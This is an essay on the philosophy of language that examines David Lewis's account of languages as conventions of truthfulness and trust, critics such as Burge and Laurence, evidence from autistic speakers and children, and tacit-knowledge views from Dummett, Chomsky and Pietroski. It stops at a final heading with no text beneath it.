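# Does using a language competently require grasping what its sentences are assigned as meanings?

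## Languages as functions and language as a practice

Linguistic competence is the ability to produce and respond to the sentences of a language as their meanings require, including sentences the speaker has never encountered before. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether a competent speaker must in some way grasp which meaning goes with which sentence. The disagreement is hard to follow partly because the word "language" has two different uses. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) distinguished these uses and proposed an account of how they are related.

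His main statement is the paper "Languages and Language", which Gunderson (1975) published in *Language, mind, and knowledge*. Lewis organized it as a thesis, an antithesis and a synthesis. The thesis is about *a* language, such as English or Welsh, which he describes as a mathematical function that assigns a meaning to each of certain strings of sounds or marks. The antithesis is about language, without the article, as something people do. Someone makes sounds for a reason, expecting others to come to believe something or act in some way, and the others respond for reasons of their own. On this view, language is a rational social activity and part of the natural history of human beings. Lewis accepted both descriptions, and the synthesis is his account of how a population comes to use one function rather than another.

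### Sentence meanings as sets of worlds

A function needs values, so the thesis needs an account of what meanings are. In *General Semantics*, Lewis (1970) proposed first asking what a meaning does and then finding something that does it. A sentence's meaning determines whether the sentence is true or false, given how things are. A possible world is a complete way things might be, so a sentence's meaning assigns "true" or "false" to each possible world. The set of worlds assigned "true" carries the same information. In Lewis's simplest version, the sentence's meaning is this set, which is also called its truth condition. The meaning of "Porky grunts" is the set of all worlds in which Porky grunts.

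When Lewis insisted on truth conditions, he was arguing against some linguists of the 1960s who explained the meaning of a sentence by translating it into "semantic markers", the vocabulary of an artificial notation he nicknamed Markerese. He objected that a person could know the Markerese translation of an English sentence without knowing anything about when the sentence would be true. He thought translation into Latin might serve as well. Such translations pair symbols only with other symbols and leave out the relation between symbols and everything else, which Lewis considered the whole subject of semantics.

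Lewis knew that the set of worlds is a simplification. "Today is Tuesday" and "I am Porky" change their truth value with the day and the speaker, so *General Semantics* replaces the world with an index of eight coordinates: a world, a time, a place, a speaker, an audience, the objects pointed at, the preceding discourse, and a series of values for any variables. Sets of worlds or indices are also too coarse to serve as meanings. All tautologies are true everywhere and so get the same set, yet Lewis thought it absurd to say that they all have the same meaning. Neither complication matters much for the question of what speakers must grasp, and the simple version is far easier to work with.

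### A village with two sentences

Suppose lookouts on a mountain pass can see the weather there, but the people in the village below cannot. There are only three possible worlds. In w1 a mild rain is falling on the pass, in w2 it is snowing, and in w3 the sky is clear and the ground is frozen. The lookouts have two sentences to call down, "mip" and "tok".

Let L be the function that pairs "mip" with {w1, w2}, the worlds in which something is falling from the sky, and "tok" with {w2, w3}, the worlds in which it is freezing. Let L' be the rival function that swaps the two sets.

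| World | "mip" in L | "tok" in L | "mip" in L' | "tok" in L' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1: mild rain | true | false | false | true |
| w2: snow | true | true | true | true |
| w3: clear frost | false | true | true | false |

Both are languages in Lewis's sense, and there are others. Three worlds form eight sets, counting the empty one, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 ways to give meanings to two sentences. All 64 functions exist, in whatever way mathematical objects do, whether or not anyone uses them.

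L pairs whole sentences with meanings and has no entries for words. Word meanings belong to a grammar, which consists of a finite lexicon of words with their meanings, plus rules that build sentences from the words and derive the sentences' meanings. Any real language needs something like this, because a finite lexicon has to yield an unlimited number of sentences. In *David Lewis and his place in the history of formal semantics*, the linguist Kratzer (2021) gives an example grammar with ten words and four rules. Two of the rules can apply to their own output, so the grammar generates sentences of any length, such as "Some curious curious detective meditates and every curious alert scholar ruminates".

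A grammar determines the language it generates, but many grammars can generate the same language L, as even the village example shows. One grammar lists "mip" with the meaning {w1, w2} and "tok" with {w2, w3}, and its only rule is that a word standing alone is a sentence with the word's own meaning. A second grammar lists "mip" with {w3} and "tok" with {w1}, and its rule is that a word standing alone is a sentence true in exactly the worlds that the word's meaning leaves out. Removing w3 from the three worlds leaves {w1, w2}, and removing w1 leaves {w2, w3}, so the second grammar also generates exactly L, although in it the word "mip" means clear frost. The function L therefore gives no basis for choosing between the two grammars.

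In richer grammars, word meanings are a different sort of thing from sentence meanings. Lewis's example is "alleged". There is no set of alleged things from which one could pick out the alleged Communists, since an alleged Communist may not be a Communist. So he assigned the adjective a function that takes the meaning of "Communist" and returns the meaning of "alleged Communist". Someone who asks whether speakers grasp "the meanings" of their language may be asking about L or about some grammar for L, and the answers can differ.

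### Why Lewis wanted both

In *General Semantics* Lewis distinguished the description of possible languages and grammars as abstract systems from the description of the psychological and social facts that make one of these systems the one a person or population uses. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics," he wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* calls the corresponding inquiries semantic theory and foundational theory of meaning.

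Studying either the function or the practice alone leaves something out. The function L contains no people, so studying it cannot show whether the villagers speak L, L', or one of the other 62. Without a function, even a record of every call and every journey over the pass would not let anyone say that a particular call was false, or what it would have told the villagers in weather that has not yet come. A call is true or false only in some L. Richard Holton linked the two topics in *Lewis*, a 2005 MIT course handout, by asking what makes it correct to use a certain abstract object to characterise how a certain population talks.

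According to Kratzer, Lewis came to his answer late and rather suddenly. In 1967, while revising his doctoral dissertation into the book *Convention*, he told the philosopher W. V. Quine in a letter that the dissertation's theory of linguistic conventions had "no visible connection with referential semantics", the study of how expressions relate to the world. He then saw that for any possible language L there is a regularity of telling the truth in L. A convention must have alternatives, and the alternatives to this regularity are the regularities of telling the truth in every other possible language. The social practice consists in a population's having settled on one of these languages, which are themselves abstract functions.

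### Truthfulness and trust

The account relies on two terms, "truthful" and "trusting." A speaker is truthful in L if she tries not to utter sentences that are false in L. A hearer is trusting in L if he believes that the sentences others utter are true in L.

In w1, where it is raining, a lookout who is truthful in L may call "mip" but must not call "tok". A lookout who is truthful in L' may call "tok" but not "mip". A villager who trusts in L hears "mip", concludes that something is falling, and packs a cape. One who trusts in L' concludes from the same call that it is freezing and packs ice spikes. If the lookout is truthful in L but the villager trusts in L', then in w1 she calls "mip", he concludes that the world is w2 or w3, and he goes up in the rain with spikes and no cape.

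When it snows (w2), both sentences are true in both languages, so a lookout who calls either one is truthful in both L and L'. If it snowed every day, her calls would never show which function she was using. The villagers would still draw different conclusions from "mip", because one who trusts in L rules out frost under a clear sky, while one who trusts in L' rules out rain. Trust therefore lets the definition distinguish languages that truthfulness alone could not, though it doesn't solve the harder problem of rival functions that agree on all actual use.

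Being truthful in L only requires trying to avoid saying anything false in L. A lookout who mistakes the rain for snow and calls "tok" in w1 is therefore still truthful in L, although what she says is false. A village where nobody ever called out would also count as truthful, in all 64 languages at once. Lewis's full definition excludes that case. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a population P uses a language L if and only if P has a convention of truthfulness and trust in L, sustained by an interest in communication.

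The village resembles one of Lewis's own examples. The sexton of Boston's Old North Church can see how the British are coming and Paul Revere cannot, so the sexton signals to him by hanging one or two lanterns in the belfry. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, set this out as a game. The sexton can use the code "one if by land, two if by sea" or the swapped code, and Revere can read the lanterns by either. Both get a payoff of 1 if their codes match and 0 if they don't. Each matching pair is an equilibrium, meaning that neither man has a reason to switch if the other doesn't. Since the codes are equally good, each man chooses based on what he expects of the other.

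Lepore and Stone also point out that, on this account, nothing in the lantern game separates a report from an order. One lantern means "the British are coming by land" just as much as it means "prepare the land defences". In ordinary talk, a hearer who learns that it is snowing may do many different things about it. The one response that goes with hearing a statement is coming to believe it, and believing is not an action. That was awkward for Lewis's 1969 book, where he had defined conventions as regularities in action only. In his 1975 paper he widened the definition to include regularities of belief.

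### The six conditions

The widened definition has six conditions, which need only hold nearly always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* gives them in short form. For the regularity of being truthful and trusting in L, they come to this:

1. Everyone conforms. The lookouts try to call "mip" only when something is falling, and the villagers who hear "mip" believe that something is.
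2. Everyone believes that the others conform. A lookout expects the villagers to take "mip" that way, and they expect her to mean it that way.
3. That belief gives each person a reason to conform. The lookout who wants the villagers dry has a practical reason to call "mip" in the rain, and the villagers have a reason to believe her, since a truthful lookout's "mip" is evidence of rain or snow.
4. People generally prefer that all conform rather than all but a few. Nobody in the village is glad of the one lookout who calls in L'.
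5. Some other regularity could have met the third and fourth conditions. Truthfulness and trust in L' would have kept the village just as dry.
6. The first five conditions are mutual knowledge. The villagers know that they hold, know that the others know it, and so on.

In 1975 Lewis changed the third condition to refer to people's reasons instead of what they prefer to do. A preference about one's own beliefs has little bearing on ordinary conversation, but a reason can be a reason for believing as well as for acting, so "reason" covers both the lookout and the villager. Together with the second condition, the third also explains why the practice lasts. When people conform, they come to expect conformity from one another, which gives them reason to conform again. The practice doesn't need a founding agreement, which would itself have required a language.

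Some critics doubt that any such convention exists. Wayne Davis and Bernard Williams, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, find it far from obvious that speakers generally tell the truth or trust one another, as the first condition requires. The same entry also reports an objection to the third condition, that even where people are mostly truthful and trusting, a speaker need not have a reason to be truthful. A lookout who wants the pass to herself on a fine frosty morning may call "mip" precisely because the villagers will believe her. Driving on the right is different, since almost no one wants a collision, whereas deception is a normal part of talk. The objection seems fair against the claim that expected truthfulness always gives people reason to be truthful. It is weaker against the idea that the village uses L, because to deceive anyone the lookout has to pick a sentence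 that is false in L, and "tok" would not have worked.

The sixth condition bears more directly on competence, because it concerns what the parties know. Tyler Burge described an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. They do not know that the fifth condition holds, so the sixth fails. Burge held that convention still governs their speech, and that Lewis had credited speakers with more understanding of their own practice than they need. He did not dispute that a convention must have an alternative, only that the participants must know of it. The example is persuasive on that point, because if the villagers were certain that "mip" came down from the gods with its meaning attached, they would call and pack exactly as before.

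### Four things that grasping L could mean

Burge's case raises the question of how much a speaker must have in mind. The phrase "grasping L" doesn't settle this, because it can mean at least four things.

Explicit grasp is having a concept of the function L itself. A visiting linguist who works out the table for "mip" and "tok" has this concept, but she may still be very bad at calling down the weather, so explicit grasp does not guarantee competence. Few villagers would understand her if she described the function to them.

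Recognitional grasp asks for less. A villager has it if he can tell uses that conform to L from uses that do not. He hears "mip", climbs up into clear frost, and tells the lookout that she got it wrong. He needs no concept of a function or of a possible world to do this, and he could do it while believing that no other language was possible. (The beliefs that Lewis's second condition asks for are expectations about what other people will do, and these do not require a concept of the function either.)

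On a third possibility, tacit grasp, the speaker has an internal state whose causal structure mirrors a grammar for L, whether or not she can become aware of it. Different grammars generate the same L, and here the difference matters. Suppose one lookout's mind works like the first village grammar, with a separate entry for each sentence, and another's works like the second, with two entries and a single step that inverts each one. They make identical calls, but an injury that removed the single step would spoil both of the second lookout's sentences, while the first lookout could lose "mip" and keep "tok". Tacit grasp is a claim about such inner differences, so a record of correct calls does not establish it.

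The remaining case is mere conformity, in which the use fits L without any of these kinds of grasp. A newcomer who can't see the weather might simply repeat whatever the next lookout calls. His calls would be true in L for as long as the other lookout's were. Lepore and Stone describe a similar case in honeybees, whose waggle dance shows other bees the distance and direction of nectar. Different species seem to dance differently, so the code could have been otherwise, but no bee need have any expectations about the others, and the coordination may be innate. If something in a bee's nervous system mirrors the structure of the code, however, bees have more than mere conformity. Ruth Millikan made a stronger claim about human beings. On her account, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce largely because there is precedent for it, and a society that kept one up out of unreflective conformism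 would still have a convention.

The dispute is over which of the four competence requires. Hardly anyone would call the echoing newcomer competent, since he cannot continue once his neighbour stops speaking. The difficult case is a speaker whose use continues to fit L without his copying anyone, even for sentences nobody has uttered before. One can hold that only tacit grasp could explain this use, that recognitional grasp is enough, or that a speaker who uses the sentences correctly has nothing further to grasp.

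Language models have made that case practical. A language model is a computer program, nowadays a large neural network, that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, over an enormous quantity of text, so that the fragments that actually came next get higher probabilities. Developers usually then train the model further on example answers and on feedback about its own answers. They do not give the model a function from sentences to sets of possible worlds at any stage.

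## Lewis's view that speakers need expectations, not a concept of the function

Nobody gives human speakers a function that assigns meanings to sentences either, and Lewis thought they could use a language without any concept of it. In his view, they need a large stock of expectations about one another. He argued for this in the final part of "Languages and Language", a paper in Gunderson's collection, where he answers a series of objections. Three of his answers concern what a speaker must have in mind.

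### Expecting conformity to L without a concept of L

One objection is that only a set theorist could take part in a convention of truthfulness and trust in L. L is built from sets of possible worlds, and for a natural language it would have to be more elaborate, to allow for ambiguity and commands. The objector argues that ordinary people have no concept of such an object, so they cannot expect one another to conform to a regularity that involves it. If that were right, Lewis's second condition, that everyone believes the others conform, would fail in every actual population.

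Lewis replies that the conclusion does not follow. A villager needs only expectations about what other people would do and come to believe in particular situations. He expects the lookout not to call "mip" under a clear sky, and he expects his neighbour, on hearing "mip", to think that something is falling. Given any episode, real or imagined, he can tell whether it fits his expectations. Lewis counts the villager as expecting conformity to L provided that every episode that would fit those expectations is one that we, though not he, could describe as truthfulness and trust in L.

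Let E be the set of episodes that fit the villager's expectations and C the set of episodes that conform to truthfulness and trust in L. He expects conformity if E ⊆ C. His expectations determine E, and only a theorist describing C needs to mention L. E will usually be smaller than C, because the villager expects other things too, for instance that nobody will sing the calls. The imagined episodes are essential because, where it only ever snows, the calls alone cannot distinguish L from L', but the villager's expectations about rain or clear frost can.

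Lewis had drawn a similar distinction in *Convention*, using two terms from medieval logic. One can expect a regularity to hold *in sensu composito*, by thinking in general that everyone conforms to it, or *in sensu diviso*, by expecting each person in each case to do what in fact conforms to it. A convention requires only expectations *in sensu diviso*. This seems right, and not only for language, since many people who could not say what a musical scale is will wince when a singer sings a note outside the key.

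A language with only two sentences makes the villager's task look easier than a real speaker's. Suppose the village adds a word "ba", which turns any sentence into its denial. "Ba mip" is then true only in w3, "ba ba mip" is true in w1 and w2, and so on without end. Nobody can hold infinitely many expectations in mind, so most of them must be potential, meaning that the villager would form them if the sentences came up. Lewis granted that perhaps the only way to explain such an infinite system is that the villager has some unconscious counterpart of a concept of L, such as an internally represented grammar. He thought it made no difference whether this was so, because he wanted to say which expectations a normal speaker has, and he left it to psychologists to find out how a mind produces them.

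A related objection is that the parties to a convention ought to know what it is, yet no one can fully describe the conventions of English. Lewis answered that people may know a convention they cannot state. It is enough that they can recognise conformity and nonconformity to it and can try to conform. If speakers have the relevant expectations, little further argument is needed to show that they have this recognitional grasp, because they can already tell when something goes against those expectations.

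A truthful speaker can still say something false by mistake. When a lookout takes rain for snow and calls "tok", a villager standing in the rain can tell that the call is false without thinking about the lookout's mind. To tell whether she broke the convention, he has to consider whether she was mistaken or lying. Recognising which calls are true in L is therefore less demanding than recognising who is being truthful, and recognitional grasp of L requires only the first ability.

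### Languages without internal grammars

Lewis's account would be much simpler if he could replace the expectations with an internal grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that speakers have an unconscious grammar, which suggests defining a population P as using a language L if and only if everyone in P has an internal representation of a grammar for L. Speakers would then not need to hold any views about one another.

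Lewis was tentatively prepared to accept this as a scientific hypothesis, but he rejected it as an analysis of what "P uses L" means. A scientific hypothesis only has to be true of the actual world, whereas an analysis has to hold in every possible case, so a single conceivable exception refutes it. For example, doctors could identify scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamin C. Researchers later discovered that a lack of the vitamin causes every case, but that discovery did not give the meaning of the word "scurvy".

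The exception Lewis had in mind is a population that uses a language although its members have no internally represented grammar. Suppose neurologists examined the lookouts and found nothing that corresponded to either of the two village grammars. The villagers would still pack capes on hearing "mip", and a lookout who wanted the pass to herself could still deceive them by saying it. It would be odd to conclude that the village had no language. As Lewis writes, "languages might be used by populations even if there were no internally represented grammars". The Chomskyan blog post *I before E Lewis language and languages* (2012) quotes this claim to criticize it and asks why anyone should suppose that a learner acquires something that pairs strings with meanings.

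Lewis also doubted that a population could be said to use one grammar rather than another that generates the same L, writing that he knew of "no promising way to make objective sense" of the idea. The doubt is reasonable for a population. If half the lookouts had the first village grammar in their heads and half had the second, they would all use L, but the village would have no single grammar. The doubt is less convincing for one lookout, since an injury might reveal which grammar she had.

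The case against defining language use in terms of internal grammars depends on a judgement about an imagined discovery, and a committed Chomskyan may not share that judgement. Still, anyone who can make sense of the neurologists' report has reason to reject the definition. Lewis tested that definition by asking whether people could use L without having what it requires, and his own definition should be tested in the same way.

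### What a speaker still has to believe

According to these replies, speakers don't need explicit grasp, and tacit grasp is optional. They still need recognitional grasp, and they must think a good deal about other people. A lookout must believe that the villagers will believe something is falling when they hear "mip", which is already a belief about beliefs. Lewis's sixth condition, mutual knowledge, adds further layers without limit.

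Lewis later restated the account in *Meaning Without Use*. There, a truthful speaker is one who utters no sentence that is false in L, and trust is the expectation that others will be truthful. This sounds less psychological than the 1975 version, at least on the speaker's side, but it still involves expectations about expectations. If trust is an expectation, then a lookout who expects the villagers to be trusting expects them to expect others to be truthful.

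A defender of Lewis might adapt the reply that worked against the set theorist and say that the lookout may have no concept of belief. She expects people to reach for their capes, and only the theorist describes this as expecting them to believe that something is falling. But although the villager's particular expectations never mentioned L, some of them do concern belief, and Lewis relied on those to answer the objection. If we limit them to expectations about packing and climbing, the account cannot distinguish a statement from an order, just as it could not in the lantern game.

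The philosopher Stephen Laurence has argued since 1996 that this whole approach is mistaken. Laurence (1998), *Convention-based semantics and the development of language*, uses "convention-based semantics" for a family of theories, descended from the British philosopher Paul Grice, that try to ground the meaning of sentences in what he calls a "complex web of beliefs and intentions". He objects to giving a single analysis for English sentences, pantomime, the flashes of a lighthouse and the hand signals that help a friend reverse her car. The lanterns in Boston and the calls on the mountain pass belong on that list too. He does not object to explaining language by way of thought. His alternative, which draws on Chomsky, is that an utterance has its meaning, as it has its syntax, because of the mental representations that the language-processing part of the mind assigns to it, with no role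 for beliefs about other people's expectations.

The complaint that Lewis's account lumps sentences together with lighthouse signals does not seem decisive on its own. The two might have the same basis and differ in complexity, and Lewis's functions can be as complex as anyone likes. Laurence's alternative has more force, because it differs from Lewis's account on a case that might really occur, in which two people process English in the same way but one of them has no beliefs about what others believe. On Laurence's account both speak meaningful English, while on Lewis's only the person who has such beliefs is party to the convention.

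### Speakers who struggle with other people's beliefs

Pagin and Glüer (2003), in *Meaning Theory and Autistic Speakers*, argued against Grice and Lewis that some competent speakers cannot think the thoughts about thoughts that both theories appeal to. According to Grice, a speaker means something when she intends to produce a belief or an action in her hearer, and intends this to come about partly because the hearer recognises that intention. On Pagin and Glüer's reading of the psychological research, some autistic people have enough linguistic ability to qualify as speakers, but their capacity to understand what it is to have a belief is severely impaired.

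Much of that research uses the false-belief task. The participant watches Sally put a marble in one place and leave. Anne then moves it, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer correctly, the participant has to recognize that Sally has a false belief. In the experiment that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, 23 of 27 typically developing children answered correctly, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Of the 20 autistic children, 16 failed, although their average language scores were well above those of the children with Down's syndrome.

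The argument about meaning depends partly on how well someone can speak and still fail false-belief tasks. Francesca Happé compared results on these tasks with verbal mental age, the age at which an average child does equally well on language tests. In her 1995 study, typically developing children had an even chance of passing two such tasks at a verbal mental age of four, and autistic participants at a little over nine. An autistic child with the verbal scores of an ordinary seven-year-old would therefore be more likely to fail than pass. Verbal scores depend heavily on vocabulary and do not measure everything about competence, but no one doubts that ordinary seven-year-olds speak their language.

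The village shows how someone might combine the two. Suppose two lookouts are on the pass in clear frost, and one of them, half asleep, calls "mip". If the other understands that the villagers now believe something false, she will expect them to pack capes. If she doesn't understand that people can have false beliefs, she will expect them to pack ice spikes, because the weather requires them. On most days this gap in her understanding would not show, because the calls are true and the beliefs they produce agree with the weather, so she can predict what the villagers will do from the weather alone.

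The same example suggests a partial defence of Lewis. A lookout with no concept of false belief might still understand that the villagers do not know the weather until she calls, and that they know it afterwards. That may be close to what his second condition requires in ordinary cases. If so, passing the false-belief task takes more than meeting Lewis's condition, and people who fail the task may still have the expectations he requires.

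There are further reasons not to read too much into the failures. Begby notes that deaf people who acquired language late do poorly on false-belief tasks, yet many of their everyday activities require complex social coordination. He concludes that the results give no decisive reason to think these people have a special deficit in social thinking. Lara Green (2024), in *Investigating visual perspective taking and belief reasoning in autistic adults*, notes that typically developing children tend to pass at four or five, and that autistic children typically start to pass later, with many eventually passing. Many autistic adults who pass such tests still report difficulty working out what others think.

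That last finding may reflect how people pass the test. *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?* describes a 2009 experiment in which Atsushi Senju and colleagues recorded where participants looked while waiting for Sally to search for the marble. Non-autistic people looked ahead to the place where she falsely believed it to be, but autistic adults who answered the spoken version correctly did not. Other laboratories have since had trouble reproducing the looking effect even in non-autistic people, so the result should be treated with caution. Lewis's account can accommodate these autistic adults because he allowed the knowledge in his sixth condition to be merely potential, available to someone who thought hard enough. People who can work out Sally's belief when asked have at least that kind of knowledge.

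The layers above the first are harder to test. A second-order task asks what one person thinks that another person thinks, which is the first step up in Lewis's sixth condition. The training site Behaviorist Book Club summarises an experiment with 12 autistic people and 12 people with intellectual disability, matched on verbal ability and IQ, all of whom had passed an ordinary false-belief test. The two groups did not differ on a new second-order task. This comparison is important for a theory of autism but hardly matters for Lewis's account, because a competent speaker who cannot do the task is a counterexample whatever their diagnosis.

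One could also question whether the speakers in Pagin and Glüer's argument are fully competent, since autistic people often have trouble in conversation. *Pragmatic abilities in autism spectrum disorder* (de Villiers 2007) distinguishes semantic abilities, which concern the standing meaning an expression keeps across contexts, from pragmatic abilities, which concern its appropriate use. L contains standing meanings, so someone who misses irony, or talks too long about trains, may still use and understand each sentence as L requires. Such difficulties are therefore a poor reason to deny that these speakers are competent in the relevant sense.

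On balance, the evidence shows that verbal ability can develop years before success in reasoning about false beliefs. This poses a difficulty for any theory on which speaking a language consists partly in such reasoning. The evidence does not show that any fluent adults lack a notion of belief entirely.

### Young children

Typical children raise the same difficulty, since three-year-olds say sentences that nobody taught them and most still fail the false-belief task. Lewis discussed young children in 1975 while answering a different objection, that talking is mostly habit and hardly ever rational. He replied that an action can be both habitual and rational. A habit is under rational control if the person would override it as soon as it stopped serving her desires according to her beliefs, and adult speech is a habit of this kind.

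Lewis conceded that young children's speech might not be rational, since their verbal habits might persist even if those habits stopped doing them any good. In that case, he said, he would deny that the children were yet party to the conventions of language or normal members of the population that uses it. He suggested that people may acquire language first and that it becomes conventional for them afterwards. He was describing speakers who have finished learning, and he had no theory of how they learned.

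This reply is consistent, but it doesn't address the difficulty that the false-belief task reveals. Lewis leaves children out because their habits may escape rational control. Yet a three-year-old who asks for juice and gets milk will try again in other words, so her habits do respond to her wishes. She may well belong to the convention if the test is rational control, but perhaps not if the test is having beliefs about beliefs. The reply also doesn't cover an autistic adult who has finished learning the language and uses it sensibly to get what he wants, so autistic speakers are a better test of Lewis's theory than children are.

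It is also unclear how much young children understand of other minds. Simons (2016), in *Convention, Intention, and the Conversational Record*, argues from language acquisition for Grice's view that intentions to communicate are explanatorily more basic than conventions. If that is right, children may start with some understanding of their hearers and use it to learn the conventions. But intending to communicate need not include expecting the community to conform to a regularity, so the argument supports Lewis's conditions only indirectly.

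In *Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms*, Staudacher (2010) concludes that none of the current conventionalist theories is adequate, and adds social norms to conventions. He describes norms as allowing for parties of unequal power. That might fit the case of children, because adults can correct a child's "tok" long before she has views about what anyone believes.

### A weaker form of common knowledge

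Lewis saw that his sixth condition was strong, and he suggested that a negative version might be enough, in which no one disbelieves that the other five conditions hold, no one believes that others disbelieve this, and so on. The original condition was meant to ensure stability, so that if people tried to retrace one another's reasoning, what they found would not undermine their confidence. The absence of contrary beliefs alone might ensure this.

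The change removes the need for an infinite hierarchy of knowledge. A child who never thinks about what others believe satisfies the weaker, negative version because she disbelieves nothing on the subject. Members of Burge's isolated society still fail it, because they disbelieve that any other language is possible. To accommodate them, Lewis would have to drop the fifth condition from what the parties must not disbelieve.

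More seriously, the negative version leaves the second and third conditions unchanged. The lookout must still believe that the villagers will trust her call, and this belief must give her a reason to make it. One cannot weaken the second condition in the same way, because merely lacking the belief that no one will understand "mip" does not give a lookout a reason to call it.

Another way to ease the demand on speakers is to let their expectations be unconscious. According to Stainton and Viger (2018), in *Two questions about interpretive effects*, Lepore and Stone extend Lewis's notion of convention to unconscious linguistic conventions, and even to innate universals that may have no real alternative, to meet objections from Chomskyan linguists. Unconscious expectations would explain why speakers rarely notice themselves forming any. But they would not help someone who cannot think about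 beliefs at all, because even an unconscious belief about a belief requires some understanding of what beliefs are.

Lewis's best answer may be that his definition requires its conditions to hold only nearly always. The village can use L even if one lookout in twenty has no expectations about anybody's beliefs, just as it can if a few lookouts lie. So autistic speakers do not refute his account of what it is for a *population* to use a language. But this answer does not explain what makes the exceptional lookout competent. She calls and responds as L requires, even with sentences she has never met, so if she lacks the expectations, her competence must consist in something else. The same would be true of a language model that had no beliefs about its readers.

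One can also imagine a village in which every speaker is exceptional and nobody ever thinks about what anyone believes. The lookouts call "mip" when something is falling, the villagers pack capes, and everyone corrects the others' mistakes. Children copy the practice from their parents, which would be enough to keep it going on Ruth Millikan's account of convention. These people would be poor at lying and at catching liars, but it is hard to deny that they would be using L. If so, Lewis's definition fails the test he applied to internal grammars.

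## The view that competence is tacit knowledge of a semantic theory

If nobody in that village thinks about anyone else's beliefs, something else must explain how its speakers understand calls they have never heard. Suppose a villager who knows "mip", "tok" and a few sentences with "ba", the word for denial, hears "ba ba ba tok". He rightly concludes that mild rain is falling on the pass. He can't have stored the meaning of that sentence already, because there are infinitely many sentences with "ba". The natural explanation is that he has stored the meanings of three words and a way of combining them, and works out the meanings of sentences as he needs them.

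Many philosophers and linguists extend this explanation to all speakers. They hold that something in a competent speaker encodes what the words mean and how they combine, and that she draws on it whenever she speaks or listens, although she cannot bring it to mind by trying. They call this state tacit knowledge. Johnson and Lepore (2004), in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, call theories that explain competence this way "cognitivism" and describe it as the received view in linguistics.

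The argument for this view usually begins with single sentences. *Knowledge of Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells an example of Lepore's in which Arabella shouts "It's almost midnight!" and Cinderella starts to run. To make sense of this, we credit Cinderella with the beliefs that Arabella uttered those words, that Arabella is telling the truth, and that the words mean that it is almost midnight. Without the last belief, she would have stayed where she was, as someone who knew no English would. She would also respond just as sensibly to countless sentences she has never encountered, and the best explanation seems to be that she derives their meanings from what she already believes about the words and their arrangement.

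The fact that a theory of word meanings predicts what a speaker understands does not show that she tacitly knows the theory. Equations in physics predict how a cyclist rounds a corner, but she doesn't need to know them to stay upright. Defenders of tacit knowledge have to show that the theory of meaning, unlike those equations, describes something in the person whose abilities it predicts.

### Dummett on meaning and understanding

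Lewis had described L separately from the facts about the people who use it. The British philosopher Michael Dummett (1925–2011) argued in the 1970s that a theory of meaning must also be a theory of understanding, one that explains what someone knows when she knows a language. The table that pairs "mip" with {w1, w2} does not meet this requirement until the theorist explains what it takes for a villager to know the pairing.

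Dummett held that a speaker's knowledge of the pairing is implicit, since a speaker who had to state it silently to himself would also have to understand the statement. He required the theorist to explain how speakers manifest this knowledge in what they do. The villager might do this by reaching for his cape at the right moments and objecting when someone calls "mip" in clear, frosty weather.

The theories Dummett had in mind have axioms and theorems, as geometry does. The axioms give the meanings of words and the effect of combining them, and the theorems follow from the axioms and give the meanings of whole sentences. The American philosopher Donald Davidson had proposed this form, adapting the logician Alfred Tarski's method of defining truth for artificial languages. Each theorem pairs a sentence with the condition under which it is true, so the theorems together specify L, and the axioms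 form a grammar in the sense used so far.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project*, asks how anyone could discover what goes on in actual speakers without empirical research. He answers that philosophers can devise a theory that would explain how people with finite abilities understand endlessly many sentences, if their inner states reflected it, and scientists can find out whether those states do. This account depends on what "reflected" means. On the proposal that Wright associates with Dummett, speakers literally know the axioms and use them as they are used in a derivation, though mostly without realising it.

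Dummett and Lewis agreed that talking is a rational activity. Lewis thought a speaker's reasons come from what she expects of other people, whereas Dummett thought they come at least partly from what she knows about her language. Someone could have that knowledge while giving very little thought to anyone else's expectations.

### A procedure or a set of pairs

Noam Chomsky held that this state is internal to the individual in a stronger sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idiolects* (2004) explains that, on his view, an abstract language becomes a person's own when their "language faculty", a component of the brain, represents it. Chomsky calls the internal system an I-language and contrasts it with an E-language, an external object such as a set of sentences paired with meanings. He thinks the everyday notions of English and Dutch have little scientific use. Some dialects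 of the Netherlands resemble those across the German border more than those of the Dutch coast, but people group them with the coastal dialects for political reasons.

Paul Pietroski, a philosopher and linguist, turned this contrast against Lewis in the blog post *'I' before 'E'*. Mathematicians use the word "function" both for a procedure that yields an output for each input and for the set of input–output pairs that results. Pietroski's example has two procedures:

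F(x) = |x − 1|

F(x) = +√(x² − 2x + 1)

One procedure subtracts 1 from a number x, and another computes x² − 2x + 1 and takes the square root. Given 4, the first gets 3, and the second computes 16 − 8 + 1 = 9 and also gets 3. Since x² − 2x + 1 is (x − 1)², the procedures agree for every number and determine the same set of input-output pairs, but a given machine may run one and not the other. Lewis had seen no promising way to make sense of the claim that a population uses one grammar rather than another for the same language L. Pietroski doubts that Lewis would have found the corresponding claim about a machine senseless, and he thinks claims about human speakers should be treated the same way.

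He also gives a reason to care about the procedure. English speakers can hear "Was the guest who fed waffles fed the parking meter?" only as asking whether somebody gave the guest a parking meter to eat. They cannot hear it as asking whether a guest who had received waffles then put coins in the meter, although that would be a far more sensible question. If English is a set of pairs, it lacks the pair that joins this string to the sensible meaning. A set that included the pair would be just as good, so sets alone do not explain why children acquire languages with such gaps. Pietroski's explanation is that children naturally acquire procedures that let one string carry two meanings only in restricted ways.

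This seems right about what a child acquires, and it doesn't obviously conflict with Lewis, who was explaining what makes L the language of a population. Pietroski goes further and questions whether the procedure assigns meanings to strings at all. He suggests that a sentence meaning could be an instruction to build a thought. But the thought that something is falling from the sky is true in w1 and w2 and false in w3. If the meaning of "mip" is, for a villager, an instruction to build that thought, a theorist can still pair "mip" with {w1, w2}, and L still describes what the procedure achieves.

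### Quine's Danish schoolboys

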